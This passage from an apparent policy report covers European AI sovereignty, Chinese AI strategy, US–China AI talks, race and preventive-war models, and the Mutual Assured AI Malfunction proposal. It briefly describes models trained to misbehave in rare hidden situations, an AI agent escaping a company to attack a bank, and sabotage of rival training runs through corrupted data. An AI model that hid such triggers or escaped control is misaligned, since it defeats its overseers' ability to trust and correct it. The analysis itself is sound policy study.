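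The Chinese model GLM 5.2 is good enough for much ordinary work. Barczentewicz tried it around the time of the shutdown and wrote in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2* that he expected it to manage most of the tasks for which he used American models, with more guidance and checking. He thought it was five or six months behind Mythos and Fable. This was one user's judgement, but other estimates of the gap at the time were similar.

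A model five months behind the best is a better backup when AI improves slowly. If capability doubles every nine months, the best model is about 1.5 times as capable as the backup, but if it doubles every month, the best model is 32 times as capable. Chinese models are therefore good backups if the American lead stays modest, but poor ones if believers in a decisive lead are right. They are also weaker backups in cybersecurity, where a defender with an older model may miss flaws that an attacker with a newer one can find.

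Chinese models also carry security risks. In *European AI Sovereignty Instead of Chinese Models*, Küsters responds to an article in *The Economist* that recommended them to Europe partly as insurance against the United States. Küsters accepts that the models are cheap and nearly as powerful, but warns that Europe's choice of partner raises fundamental questions of security policy. A developer could train a model to behave badly in rare situations, and buyers' tests might not reveal it. Running the model on properly isolated European servers stops it from sending data to China but doesn't remove flaws inside the model.

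The supply of new Chinese models could also stop. Downloaded copies would keep working, but Beijing or the developers could decide to keep the next generation closed, and the backup would become increasingly outdated. The US might also restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, a possibility GPPi mentions, and this could affect European firms that sell software to those companies.

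An ally could reduce these risks by choosing an open-weight model from a friendlier country. Amazon's Ergo is American, but Washington cannot recall copies that foreigners have already downloaded. In early December 2026, Ergo trailed the closed models by about three months more than China's Kimi K3.1 Pro did. Some governments may accept that lag to keep a Chinese supplier out of their hospitals or armed forces.

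### Would an American guarantee be enough?

No ally can afford to control every part of its AI. Amazon alone invested about three times as much in AI infrastructure in 2025 as the EU hopes to raise for all its AI gigafactories. Even the United States depends on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese chip factories.

The European Commission is seeking partial control over cloud and AI services. Its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would sort these services into four levels of sovereignty and security, so that governments could reserve the strictest requirements for sensitive work. The Commission stresses that it does not intend to exclude foreign firms, according to CER's *Should the EU's tech sovereignty package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026).

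Reiners thinks Washington could calm European fears by guaranteeing access to American AI. Reiners also considers the fears overblown, because the June order was a hasty reaction to a suspected flaw in a model's safeguards and the White House has less self-destructive ways to pressure allies.

When Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, went to Washington to sign the Pax Silica declaration, the EU's first request was guaranteed access to advanced chips and models. He came home without even an informal promise. Jacob Helberg, who runs Pax Silica, has since dismissed Europe's pursuit of technology sovereignty as backward.

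Even if Washington agreed to guarantee access, it could later withdraw that access. The Commerce Department kept that option open when it lifted the June order. A letter from the department promising access would not bind the next president, and perhaps not even the current one. If Reiners is right that officials acted in haste and did not mean to coerce anyone, that is only partly reassuring, because a guarantee would have to hold even when officials act in haste, and losing an AI model would harm a hospital whether or not Washington intended it.

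Chavez accepts that Washington cannot promise never to cut allies off from American AI, and proposes clear rules that Congress could eventually write into law. Such a law might require advance notice, or make the Commerce Department get the State Department's consent before cutting off an ally. It would be much harder to reverse than an official's promise. But a president would probably keep emergency powers, and Congress could change the law, so the law would make a sudden cut-off less likely but not impossible.

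Allies can make a guarantee of access to American AI more credible by threatening to retaliate if Washington breaks it. The Netherlands could delay servicing chipmaking machines, for instance, and South Korea could slow deliveries of memory chips, though both countries would damage their own industries. Keeping a tested backup is a less hostile option. If European hospitals, banks and power grids could switch to a weaker model within a day, a cut-off would do them less harm and Washington would have less to gain from threatening one. A backup would cost far less than building models as good as the best American ones, and Europe could go on using American models for most of its work.

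## What China's leaders expect from AI and how they act on it

Chinese leaders have wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017. Their main public plans mostly aim for China to lead in adopting AI, and they set no date for reaching AGI. People who study China disagree about how well these plans reflect what its leaders privately expect.

### The official texts

The State Council, China's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, 16 months after Google's AlphaGo program beat one of the world's best Go players. Planners wanted China to match the leading countries by 2020, lead in some fields by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030, in the translation by Stanford's DigiChina project. They also wanted the core AI industry to be worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion) by 2030.

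This plan comes closest of the main plans to describing a race. The planners called AI a new focus of international competition and wanted China to have a "first-mover advantage". They also wanted the armed forces to use AI in command, war-gaming and equipment. But they set 2030 as a deadline for building an industry, and did not suggest that the leading country could then stop others from catching up.

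The "AI Plus" policy, which the State Council issued in August 2025, promotes the use of AI in six fields: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. The State Council wants smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. It did not explain how officials should measure these shares, so they are a better guide to its priorities than to China's progress. A provincial official could work towards these targets by getting local factories to inspect parts with existing models, even if no Chinese company ever matched the best American model.

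China presented its Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House published its own Action Plan. The Chinese plan treats AI as a public good that countries should develop together under rules made largely through the United Nations.

The Communist Party's recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan are more competitive. In October 2025, the party's leaders called for China to "seize the commanding heights" of AI applications in industry and to take "extraordinary measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips and other technologies it still has to import.

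| Text | What officials expect from AI | Closest thing to a finish line | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI development plan, 2017 | Growth, national strength and world leadership in research | Primary world centre for AI innovation by 2030 | Command, war-gaming and equipment |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Shared development and manageable risks | None | Not covered |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | New ways of working, researching and governing | An "intelligent society" by 2035 | Not among the six fields |
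| Recommendations for the five-year plan, October 2025 | Stronger industry and faster science | None for AI | Faster development of uncrewed and "intelligent" forces |

President Xi Jinping has expressed both ambition and caution about AI. In 2018, he told the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that China had to develop AI quickly to gain the initiative in global technological competition. In April 2025, he told it to face up to China's shortcomings, become self-reliant in AI hardware and software, and concentrate on applications. He also described the risks of AI as unprecedented. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, he called AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven growth", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

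Official Chinese texts sometimes use a term that can be translated as AGI. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The term can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI, such as the technology behind ChatGPT. Translating it as "AGI" can make the Politburo seem more interested in human-level machines than it was.

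### Do Chinese leaders expect AGI soon?

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown's CSET, told the podcaster Robert Wiblin in September 2025 that China was pursuing both practical applications and general-purpose AI. But Toner saw little evidence that its leaders were "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI would arrive soon, as many people at American AI companies were. Chan's testimony to Congress supports this assessment.

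China's treatment of Nvidia suggests that its leaders don't expect AGI soon. In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export controls. Chinese regulators then summoned the company over possible security flaws and discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. A government that expected AGI within two or three years would have had a strong reason to buy every useful chip. Turning them away makes more sense for a government that expects a long competition and wants Huawei to have customers. The evidence is not conclusive, since the H20 was much weaker than Nvidia's best chips and Chinese officials may have feared that it contained a back door.

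Chinese companies are keener on both AGI and foreign chips than China's leaders are. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long named AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was certain and that superintelligence was the ultimate aim. Chinese firms have also rented restricted chips in data centres abroad. In November 2026, Washington tightened its rules on such remote access, closing a loophole that gave users access to billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's best chips, as Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*. Xi has met Liang and other technology executives, so the leadership has heard the case for AGI.

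People who think China's leaders conceal larger ambitions also point to the country's spending on chips. In 2024, the government set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, or about $47 billion. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen with former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV lithography machine. The prototype had not yet made working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for the first ones.

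These projects show how badly China wants its own chips, but it would want them for phones, cars and missiles even if AGI were impossible. The fund is about half the size of Amazon's 2025 investment in AI infrastructure, although Chinese chipmakers also get money from local governments, banks and customers. A machine that may start working in 2030 would come too late to help China if the AI race ended in 2028.

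Premier Li Qiang gave the main speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in 2024 and 2025, but in July 2026 Xi spoke there himself and called for shared rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi also told Trump twice that autumn that AI should always remain under human control. This could mean he now takes very powerful AI more seriously. But China had used nearly the same words about human control in its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, so the wording alone is weak evidence that his view has changed.

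Toner's judgement predates the advances of 2026, and Chinese leaders could have changed their minds since. Their public actions so far fit a government that considers AI extremely important, worries about some of its risks and expects to be competing for many years. Most of this evidence would also fit a secret programme to reach AGI first, though little evidence points specifically to one.

### Intelligentised warfare

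China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), divide modern warfare into three stages. In mechanised warfare, forces rely on engines and heavy weapons. In "informatised" warfare, networks connect their units. In "intelligentised" warfare, AI helps commanders understand the battlefield and make decisions, and it controls many of the weapons. The Chinese government wrote in the official English version of its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon".

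The Pentagon's reports on Chinese military power describe a related concept called multi-domain precision warfare. The PLA would combine data from sensors on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in computer networks, use AI to find weak points in the American way of fighting, and then strike them. For example, if software found that many American aircraft depended on a few tankers and a single relay satellite, Chinese forces could attack those instead of fighting the aircraft one by one.

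China's military is also buying AI. CSET studied more than 2,800 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024, and found that private companies and universities were supplying the military alongside its traditional state-owned contractors. This weakens The Cairo Review's argument that China's leading AI companies have little to do with the armed forces. Even if those companies do not work with the PLA directly, it can download their open-weight models. Procurement notices that journalists examined in 2025 mention DeepSeek.

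The Chinese Communist Party announces its military aims in its congress reports and five-year plans. Its leaders could secretly expect AI to bring dominance, but China's military doctrine does not depend on that expectation. The PLA's timetable is also slower than Hegseth's. It plans to largely complete its modernisation by 2035 and to become a "world-class" military by the middle of the century.

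An earlier CSET study reviewed dozens of articles by Chinese defence experts and found worries about poor data, vulnerable networks and AI systems that commanders could not trust. The experts wanted China to overcome these problems, and some may have exaggerated them to win funding. Even so, their articles suggest that they did not think victory was close.

### How American policy changed Chinese policy

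China and the United States have used each other's plans to justify their own. China's 2017 plan came out less than a year after the Obama administration published its reports on AI, and the NSCAI later cited China's ambitions when it told Americans they had to win.

China wanted its own chip industry well before the United States restricted AI chips. It started its national chip fund in 2014 and set targets for domestic production a year later in the *Made in China 2025* policy. American pressure made the goal much more urgent. In 2018, Washington banned American companies from supplying the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, which had to stop its main operations within weeks. Chinese officials began to speak of "stranglehold" technologies, meaning those a foreign government could damage China's economy by withholding.

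The US chip export controls of October 2022 came nine days before a party congress at which Xi called for victory in the battle for key technologies. The following March, he accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-around containment, encirclement and suppression". The controls helped Chinese chipmakers find buyers. Chinese companies had little reason to choose Huawei's chips while they could freely buy better ones from Nvidia, but after the controls they had to consider whether Washington might cut off their supply.

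China then introduced its own version of the American foreign direct product rule. Under rules it announced on 9 October 2025, a foreign company could need Beijing's permission to sell some products to another foreign country if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of a product's value. Officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports for advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses.

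China suspended those rules for a year after Trump and Xi met in South Korea in late October. In September 2026, the two governments extended the results of the Kuala Lumpur trade talks, where they had prepared the truce, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

The Cairo Review describes the contest as a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which each side's fear that the other will reach AGI first creates the race they both fear. According to the Review, officials in Beijing know the American argument about decisive strategic advantage but have probably not worked out its implications. American chip controls did more to strengthen China's belief in self-reliance than to persuade it that AGI was near. That could change if Chinese leaders concluded that Washington was restricting chips because it expected to gain power over them.

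### Models, data centres and a world organisation

China's most successful AI export is its open-weight models, which are free to download and adapt. A university in Kenya, for example, can adapt one to Swahili. DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies publish these models mainly for commercial reasons, such as attracting developers and customers for their cloud services. The government encourages open-source development in both AI Plus and the Global AI Governance Action Plan.

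Chinese companies also build networks, data centres and "smart city" systems, which often include cameras and software for the police. Drexel thinks China has an advantage in developing countries because its prices are lower and it has faced similar development problems. Drexel warns that these systems can spread Chinese methods of surveillance and censorship. Chinese rules require AI services for the public to "uphold core socialist values", and models trained to follow them may avoid subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen massacre.

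Users of an open-weight model can remove some of that censorship. In February 2025, the American company Perplexity published a version of a DeepSeek model that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects that China censors. A ministry with few AI engineers would find this harder, and removing censorship from a chatbot does not stop a police camera system from being used for surveillance.

Chips are the weak part of China's offer. Huawei makes too few to satisfy demand in China, let alone abroad. In May 2025, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Huawei AI chips by 2026, but the minister's office withdrew the statement the next day. The order would have been tiny compared with the Gulf states' plans for Nvidia chips. Toner therefore rejects the argument that China will supply the Gulf if the United States does not. The argument is more convincing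 for models, because China can supply unlimited copies of them.

| | Chinese offer | American offer |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly open-weight, and users can keep them | The best are closed, and access can end |
| Chips | Huawei's, in short supply | Nvidia's, usually with conditions |
| Infrastructure | Cheap networks, data centres and smart-city systems | Complete packages, with help from government credit |
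| Main forum | The UN and a proposed world AI organisation | Pax Silica and separate deals with partners |
| Main risks for the buyer | Censorship, surveillance and hidden flaws | A sudden cut-off and pressure to follow American export rules |

In July 2025, Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, to help countries cooperate on AI development and rules. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Xi promoted the idea at that year's APEC summit, and China directs the offer especially at developing countries. China already had some support to build on, as more than 140 countries had sponsored its 2024 UN resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI skills.

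Such diplomacy costs China little and fits its interests. China opposes "exclusive groups" and technological barriers, so a government that accepts its principles also accepts much of its case against American chip controls. A seat in Shanghai would give a small country a voice, which it lacks in decisions about Nvidia's exports, but would not provide the chips. China has also offered little money. At the APEC summit in 2026, Xi promised $20 million for cooperation on subjects including digital technology, clean energy and small businesses, less than a tenth of what the United States intends to put into its Pax Silica fund.

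The two governments also disagree about shared rules for AI. At the same summit, Trump told the other leaders that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, while Xi asked them to keep technology open. Drexel thinks the United States is still better placed to lead on international controls because it has more allies and more experience with technology diplomacy. But it would first have to want such controls, and in 2026 China was trying harder to be seen as their sponsor.

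### What the talks of 2026 produced

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024 and achieved little. According to Toner, the Americans sent some of their best AI policy experts, and the Chinese sent diplomats who specialised in the United States and knew almost nothing about AI. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. American diplomats remained sceptical of Chinese promises. Toner says many of them remember a 2015 agreement in which Xi promised that China would stop stealing companies' trade secrets, and believe it started again within months.

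Talks resumed as relations improved. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi adopted the goal of a "constructive China–U.S. relationship of strategic stability". According to a commentary from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai, the visit helped move AI into a more practical dialogue. In September, officials discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations in the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations.

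Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. According to China's account, he proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). The governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but China's version of the announcement refers only to AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump prefers the term as a name for all AI, so its use is not evidence that either government was negotiating about machines far beyond human ability.

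US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel would let each side promptly warn the other about serious incidents and that the dialogue would help prevent misunderstandings, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). For example, if an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company and attacked an American bank, Beijing could tell Washington that it had not ordered the attack. The published summaries do not define an incident or say who would answer a warning.

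Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington tightened rules on remote access to chips. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said the two had agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). EconoTimes found no specific safety mechanism in China's account of the meeting. By early December, neither government appeared to have confirmed that the exchange planned for November had taken place.

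The results are therefore one confirmed discussion and a promise to create a warning channel. Neither requires the United States or China to slow down, share a model or accept an inspection, so both countries could agree to them while still hoping to win. But China is more interested in such talks than it was in 2024, and a working channel would be valuable in a crisis. Disputes over other issues could also disrupt the talks. China has suspended other talks when it was angry with Washington, as it did after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and it held the first AI discussion as part of a trade negotiation.

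### Russia

Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, made the most famous statement of the belief that AI brings dominance. In September 2017, he told students that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". In a less quoted part of his answer, he said that no one should have a monopoly and that Russia would share its AI knowledge if it became the leader. Russia has little prospect of leading. Its economy is barely a tenth the size of China's, according to Reuters, and Western sanctions restrict its access to advanced chips. Russian companies such as Sberbank and Yandex build their own models, and Russia uses AI in drones against Ukraine, but at the end of 2024 Putin ordered his government and Sberbank to work more closely with China on AI. Putin, Trump and Xi held a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. Their joint statement, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration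 toward Peace* (2026), covers nuclear risks, fuel supplies and reform of the UN, and does not mention AI.

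## How fear of losing encourages haste and preventive force

Leaders can fear that a rival might gain lasting dominance through AI even if they aren't sure that AI will bring it. That fear can lead a government to develop AI with too little care or to use preventive force, which is attack or sabotage meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Simple mathematical models of both dangers help explain when fear of losing does the most harm.

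### A model of haste

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams that each want to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

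A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 minus its hostility towards a rival if that rival succeeds. A team with a hostility of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with a hostility of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill, their hostility is 1, and one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chooses a safety of 0.5, the trailing team can overtake it by cutting its safety to just under 0.2. It would then have nearly a 20% chance of success, which it prefers to certain defeat. The leader can prevent this by cutting its safety to 0.3, because the trailing team would then have to abandon all precautions to catch up and would gain nothing. The leader still wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster.

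When the teams know each other's skill, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by hostility, up to 1. If hostility in the example fell to 0.5, the leader could double its safety to 0.6, because the second team would have less reason to take risks.

The most surprising result is about what the teams know. The table uses the paper's formulas to calculate the chance of disaster when the largest possible skill gap matters exactly as much as dropping all precautions.

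| Number of teams | Hostility | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own skill | Everyone knows every team's skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Once teams can see that they are close, the leader has to take risks to stay ahead. The danger grows with the number of teams in all of these cases, and it falls when teams are less hostile to each other. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest building trust and merging projects. They are less sure about secrecy, because it could make agreements harder to reach.

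### How well the model fits governments

The model assumes that only first place counts. This assumption fits a contest for a decisive strategic advantage, but not one for an ecosystem or adoption lead, where a country in second place still has customers and modern armed forces. The model also assumes that a disaster hurts everyone equally. An AI that escaped human control might, but a faulty targeting system would mainly endanger the army using it and the people nearby, which would give that army its own reasons to be careful.

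AI companies could realistically trade safety for speed. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do, as Miles Brundage points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues published by the research organisation RAND. Companies had sometimes held back finished models for many months, but by 2025 they typically gave outside testers a few days or weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of this change.

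These are companies, however, and most governments don't choose how carefully they build their models. Governments influence that choice through laws and contracts, or by telling their own officials, as Hegseth did, that delay is the greater risk.

Hostility between states might exceed 1, meaning that a state would prefer an AI disaster to a rival's victory. Armstrong and colleagues leave out this case. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials could accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were to fall behind. The physicist Arthur Compton thought the Manhattan Project should accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere.

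The teams in the model also know the odds of disaster and choose their level of safety only once. Real officials disagree about the odds, and those who think the danger is tiny will take few precautions however friendly the rival is. But governments can watch each other for years and bargain. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds shared dangers such as misuse and misalignment to a game model of the race, and finds that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation.

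No government can bring about the ignorance that makes the race in the model safest, because companies advertise their results and intelligence agencies look for the rest. Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of the RAND collection that ignorance is the bigger danger, because a long period of uncertainty about rivals' progress would encourage miscalculation. She thinks a faster, more open race could be more stable. Both arguments can be right because they concern different dangers. Learning that a rival is close might make a developer cut corners on safety, but it might also stop a government from going to war over a lead that doesn't exist.

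### Why a declining state might attack

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* describes preventive war as a commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival well, but once it is strong it has every reason to demand more, and nobody can force it to keep its word. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) shows that a large, rapid shift in power can cause a war for this reason even if both sides know everything about each other's strength and aims.

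In a two-period model, two states compete for a prize worth 1 in each period. The declining state would win a war now with probability p, and a war later with the smaller probability q. It loses c by fighting, and it values a gain in the second period at d times the same gain now.

If it attacks now and wins, it holds the prize in both periods, so attacking is worth p(1 + d) − c. If it waits, the best its rival can offer today is the whole prize, worth 1. In the second period, the rival will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting, which is q − c, or nothing if that is below zero. The declining state therefore attacks if:

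p(1 + d) − c > 1 + d × max(0, q − c)

The table shows three cases in which p and d are both 0.9.

| Chance of winning later (q) | Cost of war (c) | Value of attacking now | Value of waiting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.00 | Attack |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.63 | Wait |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.91 | 1.00 | Wait |

In one case, a state attacks even though its rival offers it everything now, because it expects to get nothing later. In a second, it doesn't attack because its power declines so little that the rival can still offer it enough to keep the peace, and in a third because its losses from war would be too great.

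In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not fear an invasion. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary, Germany's ally. Russia could have promised restraint, but it could not have bound itself to that promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the First World War on its own, but thinks it made German leaders much more willing to risk war.

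The same problem affects Aschenbrenner's plan for a victorious United States to promise not to interfere in China's affairs. If China's leaders believed that American superintelligence was two years away, they would have to ask why Washington would keep that promise afterwards. The country ahead in the race might also be tempted to attack. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider states that might fight to deny a rival the advantages of AGI, as well as states that might fight to secure them for themselves.

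### Why nuclear retaliation matters so much

In the first case in the table, attacking stops being worthwhile once the cost of war rises above 0.71. If nuclear retaliation would cost the attacker ten times what the prize is worth in one period, a chance of retaliation of just over 7% would deter an attack, even if the war had no other costs. In Powell's version, which has no final period, war destroys a share of whatever the states are fighting over. His formula implies that if this share is half or more, no shift in power is large enough to make a preventive war worthwhile.

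Nuclear weapons also make falling behind less frightening. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with South Korea, China or the United States but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting more risk. If China lost the AI race but kept its nuclear forces, it could still refuse terms that threatened its survival.

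Both kinds of protection depend on leaders believing that the weapons will work. If Chinese leaders thought that American AI would soon be able to find their submarines and missile launchers, they would expect to lose their ability to retaliate and might feel they had to act first. There are good reasons to doubt that AI could do this reliably, but Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, stresses that decisions about war depend on what leaders believe. Wrongly expecting a breakthrough could therefore be as dangerous as an actual breakthrough.

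Nuclear weapons are much less useful for deterring small attacks. Hardly anyone would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a hacked data centre, so a state that fears losing the race might consider sabotage even if it would never go to war.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use the threat of sabotage to create stability. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, any state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project, so no state would try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the United States and China are already in this position.

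They set out a ladder of possible actions, from mild to severe:

- **Espionage.** Spies find out what the rival is building.
- **Covert sabotage.** Hackers or insiders corrupt the training data, or make chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints.
- **Open cyberattacks.** Hackers attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
- **Physical attacks.** Missiles or bombs hit the same targets.
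- **Wider hostilities.** The state threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

They think no state could reliably protect a project from these threats. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, to build them far from cities, and to make clear in advance how they would respond to a bid for dominance.

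The historical examples cited for preventive force include Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment programme, and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. The American plans also support the opposite conclusion, since the United States did not attack and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

MAIM works only if a state can tell that a rival is making a bid for dominance. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are running a model for customers or training one that will improve itself. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in Kreps and colleagues that inspections thorough enough to tell would expose military and commercial secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that AI companies are easy to spy on, since an undiscovered flaw in a phone or in the messaging service Slack would be enough in most cases. They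 also hope that AI inspectors could one day examine a site's code and report only whether it complied with the rules, though they call this speculative. Espionage is more practical today, but even full access to one company can't rule out a secret project elsewhere.

A nuclear test is easy to recognise, but companies are automating AI research gradually, so it is hard to say when a rival should consider this intolerable. Mueller warns that if a state draws an exact red line, its opponent can safely go right up to it. Hendrycks and colleagues want inspections to separate dangerous projects from data centres that merely serve customers, but a company can use the same chips for both and switch between them faster than diplomats could meet.

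An attack on a rival's AI project could escalate, because the victim may hit back harder. A state that is losing the race might gladly sacrifice its own AI industry to destroy the leader's, which earlier work co-authored by Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen in chess. A threat to retaliate in kind wouldn't deter such a state, so the leader would have to threaten something worse. Hendrycks and colleagues see the unpredictability of training runs as an advantage, because it helps hide sabotage and limits the diplomatic damage. But an attacker that expects to remain hidden has little fear of retaliation, and a company whose training run failed because of a software bug might blame a foreign government.

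Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states can avoid bombing anything if they become better at cyberattacks, and that remote data centres would keep cities out of danger. Mueller is also fairly optimistic that large wars will be avoided, because the harm they would do is obvious and leaders don't usually take huge risks knowingly. He worries more about limited attacks that seem low-risk and deniable but could grow into larger conflicts.

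Mueller also doubts that China would want to attack. China could let American companies do the expensive research, then copy the results and try to use them better. Sabotage would then destroy what China hoped to steal. This strategy fits China's record as a fast follower. MAIM is therefore more convincing as a warning about what a bid for dominance could provoke than as a description of how the two countries already behave.

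*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* calls MAIM compelling but proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, focus on resilience. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disable and to prepare for rivals' AI-enabled weapons, however the race develops. Rivals are less tempted to launch an attack that would achieve little, and better defences need not threaten anyone. But making AI projects harder to disable conflicts with MAIM, which relies on every country's largest projects remaining vulnerable.

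### What allies risk

Many of the places an enemy could attack to slow American AI are in other countries. Mueller's list of possible targets includes chip factories, data centres, power supplies and researchers. An enemy might think it safer to hit Taiwan's chip factories or the Gulf's data centres than to strike the United States. Iran has already attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf, though not to stop AGI.

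Mueller suggests spreading AI facilities among allies as one way to make the system more resilient. This helps the United States more than it helps the host. In an attack, the United States may lose a tenth of its computing power, while the host may lose its only large data centre and some of its people. Small, crowded countries such as Singapore also can't follow the advice to build far from cities.

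An ally could also share the blame for American sabotage. Suppose the United States disabled a Chinese training run using intelligence gathered from a base in Japan. China might retaliate against Japan, whether or not the Japanese government had known of the operation. Japan would want to be consulted first, but covert sabotage depends on telling as few people as possible. Allies may therefore fear entrapment, or being drawn into a conflict by American actions. They may also fear abandonment, for example that the United States would not risk a confrontation with China over a cyberattack on a Dutch or Korean factory.

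A conflict that starts with a smaller country can also draw in the great powers. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, multiply the chances of each step from a local war to a great-power war. For illustration, suppose a local war has a 20% chance of drawing in great powers on opposite sides, their involvement has a 10% chance of producing a dangerous crisis, and diplomats defuse 90% of such crises. The chance that the local war leads to a great-power war is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2%. If faster weapons gave diplomats less time and they defused only 80%, the risk would double to 0.4%.

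No proxy conflict turned into a great-power war during the Cold War. Kempkey and colleagues attribute this partly to direct communication between the superpowers and to leaders having hours to decide. They think AI could weaken these safeguards, and name the South China Sea as one place where an alliance could pull a great power into a conflict. The Philippines, an American treaty ally, has a long-running dispute with China there. Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate how much AI would increase the risk.

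### How a leader could reassure its rivals

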